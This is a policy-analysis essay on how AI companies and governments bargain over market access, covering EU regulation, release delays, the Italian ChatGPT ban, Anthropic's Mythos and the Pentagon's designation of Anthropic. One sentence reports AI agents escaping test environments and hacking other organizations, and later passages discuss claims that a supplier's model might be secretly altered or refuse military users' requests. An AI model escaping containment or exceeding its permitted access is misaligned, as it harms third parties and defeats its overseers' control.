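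It is hard to say whether the warning softened the law. The French, German and Italian governments pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to help European start-ups, and unlike OpenAI they had votes on the final text. A later concession also came without any company leaving the market. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act. Lobbying from inside the market seems to have helped companies more than threatening to leave.

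### Meta in Europe and Canada

Meta went further than OpenAI and withheld products. In June 2024 it paused plans to train its models on public data from its platforms in Europe. The Irish Times (2024) mentioned this pause alongside Google's late European launches. In July Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. It kept releasing text-only models there. When the first of the multimodal models came out in September, the licence denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, though they could still use products that others had built with the models.

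The main legal obstacle was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018, so Meta was not trying to stop a bill. The choice of product also suggests a real legal concern, because photographs and videos of identifiable people raise harder privacy questions than text. But Meta publicized the decision and joined a public campaign for clearer EU data rules less than a week before the September release. It probably had a real compliance problem and saw some political use in it.

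When Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, it said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but it withdrew nothing and the Act still applied to it. The consequences of refusing were modest. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust and non-signatories can expect more, and more detailed, information requests. Meta could easily accept its fallback, which was to comply with the law without the code. OpenAI would have lost all its European sales if it had carried out its warning.

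Meta carried out a threat to block news in Canada that many officials had taken for a bluff. The Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required large platforms to pay publishers for news on their services. Meta and Google both said they would remove news instead. Meta began blocking it on Facebook and Instagram in August and kept the block when the law took effect in December. Google settled in November, agreeing to pay publishers C$100 million a year. Officials had estimated Google's bill at C$172 million, so it may have gained from a threat it never carried out, though no one had agreed to that figure.

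Meta and Google faced the same law but had different fallbacks. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could drop news and keep nearly all its Canadian business. Dropping news would have made Google's search engine noticeably worse. Meta also had a reputation to protect. It had blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021, until the government agreed to amend a similar bill. Other countries were considering such laws, and paying in Canada would have weakened Meta's position everywhere else.

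For most frontier AI companies, leaving a country would mean withdrawing their main product, so their position is closer to Google's than to Meta's. Threats to drop one feature, such as voice or image generation, should therefore be more credible than threats to leave. So far, many features have been unavailable in the EU, but no major American developer has left.

### How often European launches are delayed

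The best count of release delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organization GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's American release with its EU and UK releases, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

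| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days (web app only) | none |

The study found 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. The study tentatively attributes 56 of them primarily to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and products using images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text products.

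Europeans usually got the best models on time. The 71-day wait was for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and developers in the EU could build on the model from the day of its American release. Delays became less common over the period, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security restrictions may now limit European access more than regulation does.

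The UK kept nearly the same data protection rules after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. This fits the explanation that companies delayed releases because of compliance concerns, since a company that only wanted to punish strict legislation would have had much the same reason to delay in the UK.

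The method can't rule out bargaining, though, because public explanations for late launches come mostly from the companies, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame the rules. The count also misses models that companies launched everywhere in a weaker form to satisfy Europe. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any launches, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act on general-purpose models. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, urged policymakers to weigh delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). That seems fair, but the average delay appears to do little harm.

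### What users lose: the Italian ban

Estimates of how much a country loses when a model becomes unavailable are usually guesswork, but Italy provided a natural experiment. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law and banned it. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then changed its privacy notices and age checks, and the service returned after about four weeks. A regulator imposed this loss, but Italian users would have lost the same service if OpenAI had chosen to leave.

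Two studies used data from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, to measure the ban's effects on programmers, and the results differ. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared open-source developers in Italy with similar developers elsewhere and found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered the first days of the ban. It found no systematic effect on the total output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. The papers measure different things over different periods, so they could both be right, but together they don't establish a large loss. Some Italians also never lost access because they used virtual private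 networks, which hide a user's location.

Financial studies point to more harm. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Lost output alone can't explain a gap that large. If a firm's value is the sum of its future profits discounted at 8% a year, losing a month's profit lowers that value by less than 1%. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter regulation, or the exposed firms may have had other troubles that month. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also by Bertomeu and colleagues, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms, a narrower result that is easier to interpret.

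These numbers are a poor guide to the harm a ban would do now, because ChatGPT was then four months old and people could still go back to their old habits. By 2026, models were doing long programming tasks with little supervision, and firms had built them into their products. A country that lost every frontier model would surely lose much more than 6.4% of its programmers' output. It might not lose that much if only one company's model became unavailable, because several rivals now offer something close, and most of the damage would come from the weeks spent switching.

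### The Commission's power to exclude

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to take a general-purpose model off the EU market under the AI Act, so the company offering the model is no longer the only party that can withdraw it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

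Christoph describes how the AI Office's powers over model providers escalate. The Office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider has to give access, including to source code if asked. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or refusing access.

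The AI Office can also open a structured dialogue with the company before requiring measures. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes informal compliance talks as the Commission's first tool and the new powers as reserved for cases where talks fall short.

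A threat is usually judged more credible when carrying it out would do less harm to the party making it. By that test, the European Commission's threats to investigate and fine AI companies are more credible than its threat to exclude a model from the EU market. Requesting information takes little except staff time, and a fine brings in money, but excluding a model takes it away from the European businesses that use it. Staff time is limited, however, because the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The US government might also retaliate, since it increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

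The Commission is already using these powers. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments over the summer and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

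The Commission's legal position is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. If so, withholding a model from European customers would not necessarily free the company from European oversight. If the Commission loses on this point, companies will have more reason to keep their strongest models in-house.

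### Who loses more when a model goes

Whether the company leaves or the Commission excludes it, the company loses its European sales and Europeans lose the model, so both sides are threatening the same fallback. In Nash's formula, how the two sides split the surplus depends on how much each would lose, and announcing the fallback in advance does not change that split. The announcement can only change what each side believes about the other's willingness to accept the fallback.

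The strength of a company's threat to leave a market depends largely on how easily customers can replace its model. For example, suppose a company earns €10 billion a year in profit from the EU, and its customers get €40 billion of benefit beyond what they pay but would get €36 billion from a rival's model. If the company left, it would lose €10 billion and its customers would lose €4 billion, but they would lose the whole €40 billion if all frontier companies left. One company's threat to leave therefore puts much less pressure on the EU than the prospect of a rule so strict that every company would leave. Companies that agreed to leave together would risk an antitrust case.

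A shortage of computing power makes leaving a market cheaper. Suppose the company could use the chips that serve Europe to earn €8 billion from customers elsewhere who are waiting for capacity. Leaving Europe would then cost it only €2 billion, and it might well leave over a rule that it would otherwise tolerate. This is probably the best argument for taking exit threats seriously while chips are scarce, though it weakens as companies build more data centres.

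A fine alone is unlikely to drive a large company out of the EU. If the company earns a fifth of its revenue there and half of that is profit, leaving would cost it 10% of its worldwide turnover every year. The maximum fine is 3%, so the company would lose less by staying, even if it paid that fine every year. At the same profit margin, it would gain by leaving to avoid annual maximum fines only if the EU supplied less than 6% of its revenue.

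Smaller markets have less bargaining power because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety evaluation costs about the same whether the model is then sold to 70 million people or 450 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the UK if it imposes requirements that they don't already meet elsewhere. Britain can reduce that risk by copying rules that companies already follow for the EU, but it then has less say over the rules. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal thinks companies could cut weaker states off from models in disputes over tax or content moderation. He gives no example of an AI company doing so, but his worry is reasonable because a company loses little by leaving a small country, while the country may lose a great deal if its other suppliers dislike the same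 rule.

### Mythos and the governments without it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company said it would need better safeguards before releasing the model more widely.

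This does not look like a bargaining threat. The restriction applied in the United States too, the stated danger is consistent with what the product can do, and Anthropic gave up sales without demanding anything in return. But safety reasons for limiting access do not determine who should get it. Early access went mainly to American partners, including government agencies, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports. Anthropic was in talks with US officials from the start and wrote that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

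Governments without access to the model knew it had found flaws in software their banks and ministries relied on, but they couldn't see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access, according to The Next Web. They still had some protection, because when a partner patches a widely used operating system, European users get the patch too. But they had no means of searching their own systems and no independent evidence of how dangerous the model was. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already patching flaws successfully with less sophisticated models.

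The EU's fallback improved that month. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos, which Anthropic was still holding back. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed. Thirty members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to have access.

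Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The American export order that month then cut ENISA off, though some early testers kept the preview version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In September ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

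The rival offer and the approaching legal powers probably both helped, but Anthropic was widening access anyway. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in over 15 countries. The Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference. Nor do the five months reliably show how reluctant Anthropic was, since Washington caused part of the delay.

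The Commission's legal power would in any case have covered only part of what Europe wanted. The AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to evaluate a model and its risks, but it does not clearly entitle ENISA or a national bank regulator to use the model to look for flaws in European systems. A government that wants to use a model this way still has to reach a deal with the company or a competitor.

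In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October, it opened its own programme to security professionals who pass its checks. A government that misses out on such a model may therefore have to wait only months for a substitute. In cybersecurity, even that delay can be harmful, because attackers may get the substitute at the same time.

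## Exclusion from government contracts and compulsory supply

European governments that wanted to use Mythos had to negotiate for it. The US government is a much bigger customer for AI and has legal powers over American suppliers. If it can't agree on terms with a frontier company, it can decline to buy, which takes no special power and leaves it with its own fallback. It can also worsen the company's fallback by penalizing it beyond the lost sale, for example by making other customers drop it. Or it can impose a contract that the company has no power to refuse.

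In the example from the first section, a deal is worth 100, the company's fallback is worth 20 and the government's is worth 30. The table applies Nash's formula to invented figures for each move.

| Government's move | Company's fallback | Government's fallback | Split (company–government) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declines to buy and keeps an older model | 20 | 30 | 45–55 |
| Declines to buy and switches to a close rival | 20 | 60 | 30–70 |
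| Switches to the rival and penalizes the company | −10 | 50 | 20–80 |
| Orders the company to supply | 10 | 80 | 15–85 |

The government loses 10 from the penalty because its contractors have to strip the company's software out of their own products. The compulsory contract wastes some value because an unwilling supplier gives little help. Even so, the government gains 30 by moving from the first row to the last. It could get half of that without threatening anyone if it could buy from a close rival of the company.

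### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a penalty and a compulsory contract, then imposed the penalty. The fullest account with dates is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions on the military's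 version of Claude and couldn't see how the Pentagon used it.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

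On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

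Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work.

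The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received the formal notice the same day. Another memo told Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. No agreement followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two federal courts.

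The timing favoured the Pentagon. The penalty lowered what Anthropic received during the impasse, because its other customers began to worry at once. The Pentagon gave up little during the phase-out, because it could keep using Claude for up to six months. The president also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition.

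### Each side's case

Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its terms amounted to a veto over operations. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a recent operation. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon phone it in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions.

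The America First Policy Institute thinks a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law. It also disputed the technical claims in Michael's memo. The copy of Claude on military systems does not change after delivery, and Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off. A new version reaches those systems only after the Pentagon and cloud providers have tested it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael mentioned.

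The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. In court it argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, which is harder to disprove.

The argument about control is more persuasive. A commander cannot easily stop to ask whether a particular use counts as autonomous warfare under a contract, and a supplier with a strong view on the question might refuse to provide the next model. This gives the Pentagon a reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury, or a defence contractor's accounts department, should also have to stop using Claude.

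### Finding another supplier

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic only if other companies could replace it. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes OpenAI's contract. OpenAI said it had three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

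The published wording may give OpenAI less control than that suggests. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that it ties the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. OpenAI may therefore have accepted roughly what Anthropic had refused. This seems more likely than that the limits really bind the Pentagon, because it explains why the Pentagon signed within a day of punishing Anthropic over similar restrictions.

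Other companies had agreed to the Pentagon's terms by late February, most of them for unclassified work and xAI for classified work. The Pentagon therefore had alternatives to Anthropic, and each company that accepted made it easier to refuse Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if its rivals had held out for the same restrictions. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic.

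Replacing Claude was still slow. Vetting Anthropic for its security clearance had taken 18 months, and a new supplier's model has to be tested and built into existing systems. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Endrias and Rozenshtein cite, American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after the president announced the ban. The six-month phase-out partly reflected the Pentagon's inability to switch immediately.

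Releasing a much better model can also make a company harder to replace. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, five weeks after the designation. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around the middle of that month. The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so part of the department that had excluded Anthropic was apparently adopting its newest model. Such divisions within a government can weaken its threats. Anthropic's advantage may not have lasted long, since OpenAI was offering a model with similar abilities by May.

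### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the demands the Pentagon might have made under the act. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the analysis treats the government's arguments fairly.

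The government's legal position is strongest when it orders a company to serve it before other customers. Agencies regularly use such priority orders, including for software. A priority order for Claude would have put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' requests for the same product. This would not have helped in the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude and was objecting to the terms.

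To change the terms, the government would have needed broader powers in the same part of the Act, which let the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as national defence requires. Courts have rarely had reason to interpret these powers. The government could argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same model under a different contract. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells no unrestricted version. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, though the broad wording arguably favours the government.

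An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim sweeping powers under vague laws. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help the government unlock an iPhone, though that case is only a loose precedent because it involved a much weaker statute. Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to train different values into its model would violate its freedom of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

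The Pentagon seems to have wanted different terms, which puts its demand in the contested middle of this range. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court for an emergency suspension. An order therefore has force even when its legality is doubtful, because the company has to obey while the court decides. Rozenshtein suggests that the uncertainty may have been deliberate, since the threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

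An order is less useful for obtaining models that don't exist yet. The government can demand a copy of a finished model, but it can't easily make researchers do their best work on the next one. The Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so much of what it could gain from a compulsory contract was future models. This may help explain why it chose the penalty instead, although no official has said so publicly.

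It is unclear whether the government could issue such an order today. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the Act ran only through September 2026. The administration was still using money under the Act in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. In earlier extensions, the powers to fund projects and to compel supply have had the same expiry date, so the October spending suggests that Congress renewed both, though an agency can also keep paying for commitments it made before a lapse. If the power to compel has lapsed, a president would need Congress to restore it before a threat like Hegseth's could work.

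### The designation laws and their reach over contractors

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once, so the dispute went to two courts. Both laws let officials exclude an information technology supplier to protect national security, but they differ in important details.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The secretary of war | The head of an agency |
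| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage or subversion of national security systems | Sabotage or other manipulation of information technology |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Required, but can come afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Reach over contractors | Subcontracts for national security systems | Subcontracts for the agency's work |
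| Latest ruling | California judge struck down the designation | Washington appeals court upheld it |

Before 2026 the government had publicly used these powers only once, according to Endrias and Rozenshtein. In September 2025 it barred Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. Anthropic is the first American company known to have been designated.

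Neither law lets the Pentagon control what its contractors do with their own money. The Pentagon can tell a contractor not to use Claude in a weapons system, but it can't stop the contractor from using Claude to write marketing copy. Hegseth's order of 27 February exceeded that limit. Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had followed the order literally, Anthropic could not have run its models. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a law to authorize them. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's order.

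Contractors may be afraid to defy an order even if it has no legal basis, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose among them. Judge Lin pointed out that it could enforce the order by quietly declining to renew a contract. Suppose a contractor makes $50 million a year from Pentagon work, and using Claude instead of the next-best model is worth $1 million a year to it. Even if it believed the order was unlawful, it would drop Claude if it thought keeping it brought even a 3% chance of losing that work. It would also have little reason to pay for a lawsuit on Anthropic's behalf.

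Contractors seem to have reasoned this way. In the first weeks, many of them reviewed their use of Claude, and law firms warned clients about working with Anthropic. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the appeals ruling in September, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Eliminating them goes further than the law requires, but it may still be the cheapest course for a company that can't easily separate its military work from the rest, particularly if its programmers have used Claude throughout. The trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

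### What the courts decided

Anthropic initially won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation, and the court made that result final on 27 August. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

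She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which targets covert sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and the Pentagon had accepted them for two years. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It recorded no analysis of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, as the rules require. Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and pick another supplier.

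In Washington, by contrast, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic could be enough to justify the exclusion. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was sharply critical of Hegseth.

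On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Katsas also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

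The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", though critics doubt that it covers a supplier's openly stated limits. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

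The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Katsas held that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for arguing in public. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas on the narrow exclusion from Pentagon work, because it let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting the term. Lin's account is more convincing for the wider measures, since a refused contract term can't explain a ban at the housing finance agency or Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance".

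Together the rulings leave in place the narrower penalty, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. They block the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about the wider measures but had not expected the Pentagon to use section 4713, which lets an agency head act alone and give notice later.

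The result could still change, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former officials filed briefs supporting the request.

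The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but a rehearing is plausible because the decision was split and no appeals court had considered the question before. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

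### Indispensable and dangerous at the same time

Within one week the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because national defence needed it, and then excluded the company as a threat to national security. Lin, Endrias and Rozenshtein all treat this as a contradiction. The Pentagon has no need to compel supply if it can do without Claude, and excluding Claude weakens the military if the model is essential.

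The threats to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to exclude the company from government contracts can be consistent, because they concern different versions of the deal. The Pentagon could rank an unrestricted Claude first, a rival's model second, and Claude with Anthropic's restrictions last. A compulsory contract would then secure its first choice, and exclusion would secure its second.

This reply works for the concern that Katsas accepted, that restrictions might stop Claude from working when the military needs it. Removing either the restrictions or Claude would reduce that risk. The reply fails for the concern that the government's lawyers raised before Lin, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral judgments, whatever the contract said. If the Pentagon really believed that, a compulsory contract would have been reckless, because it would have forced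 a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the armed forces and given it a new grievance.

The Pentagon's conduct fits a concern about restrictions much better than a fear of sabotage. Michael's email of 4 March makes little sense if he thought Anthropic was likely to sabotage weapons systems, but it is understandable if the designation was a way to get better terms. The White House's talks with Anthropic about Mythos in April also support this reading. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, since a buyer may reasonably tolerate a moderate risk while it finds a replacement. However, the phase-out weakens the claim that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic notice first.

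The Pentagon's threats to compel supply and to exclude Anthropic from contracts were compatible as bargaining moves, so Anthropic had no reason to dismiss them just for sounding contradictory. But they created a legal problem for the Pentagon, because each threat could be used as evidence against the other. Under the Defense Production Act, the government has to say that it needs the product, while under the designation laws it has to say that excluding the product is necessary. A government that wants to keep both options open would do better to make the threats in private, or to explain from the start that it objects to the terms.

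### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Even if "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, the predicted loss was twenty times the contract's annual value. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had other federal business too, but most of the expected damage clearly came from the penalty rather than from losing the Pentagon as a direct customer.

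These were predictions Anthropic made while asking a court for protection, which gave it a reason to estimate high. The government did not rebut them, and there was some early evidence of harm. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

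Anthropic then kept growing, and in November it completed its record stock-market listing. The government's lawyers cited reports from April and June that its revenue was rising, and argued that its valuation had risen too. They added that no federal contracts had yet been terminated, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March. Anthropic, however, maintained in September that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters.

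Anthropic's sales growth after March is weak evidence of how much damage the full threat could have done. The widest measures were in force for less than four weeks before Lin suspended them, and the prediction assumed that they would stay in force. Sales can also rise strongly and still be billions of dollars lower than they would otherwise have been. Because computing power was scarce, Anthropic could have sold the capacity freed by lost customers to others, which would hide some of the damage. The June export order, covered in the next section, also affected Anthropic's business in the same period.

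The growth shows that Anthropic could withstand the narrower exclusion, which has applied continuously since March. That should make other frontier companies less afraid of losing Pentagon work, provided they have plenty of private customers and expect the courts to block anything wider. A smaller company that depends on government contracts or needs to raise money within weeks has more reason to worry, because it could run out of cash before a judge ruled in its favour.

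## Export licensing and control over the release of models

Anthropic lost military work because of the Pentagon's designation but could still sell to nearly everyone else. Export law gave the U.S. government a much broader way to hurt the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours nobody, including Americans, could use them.

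### How export licensing works

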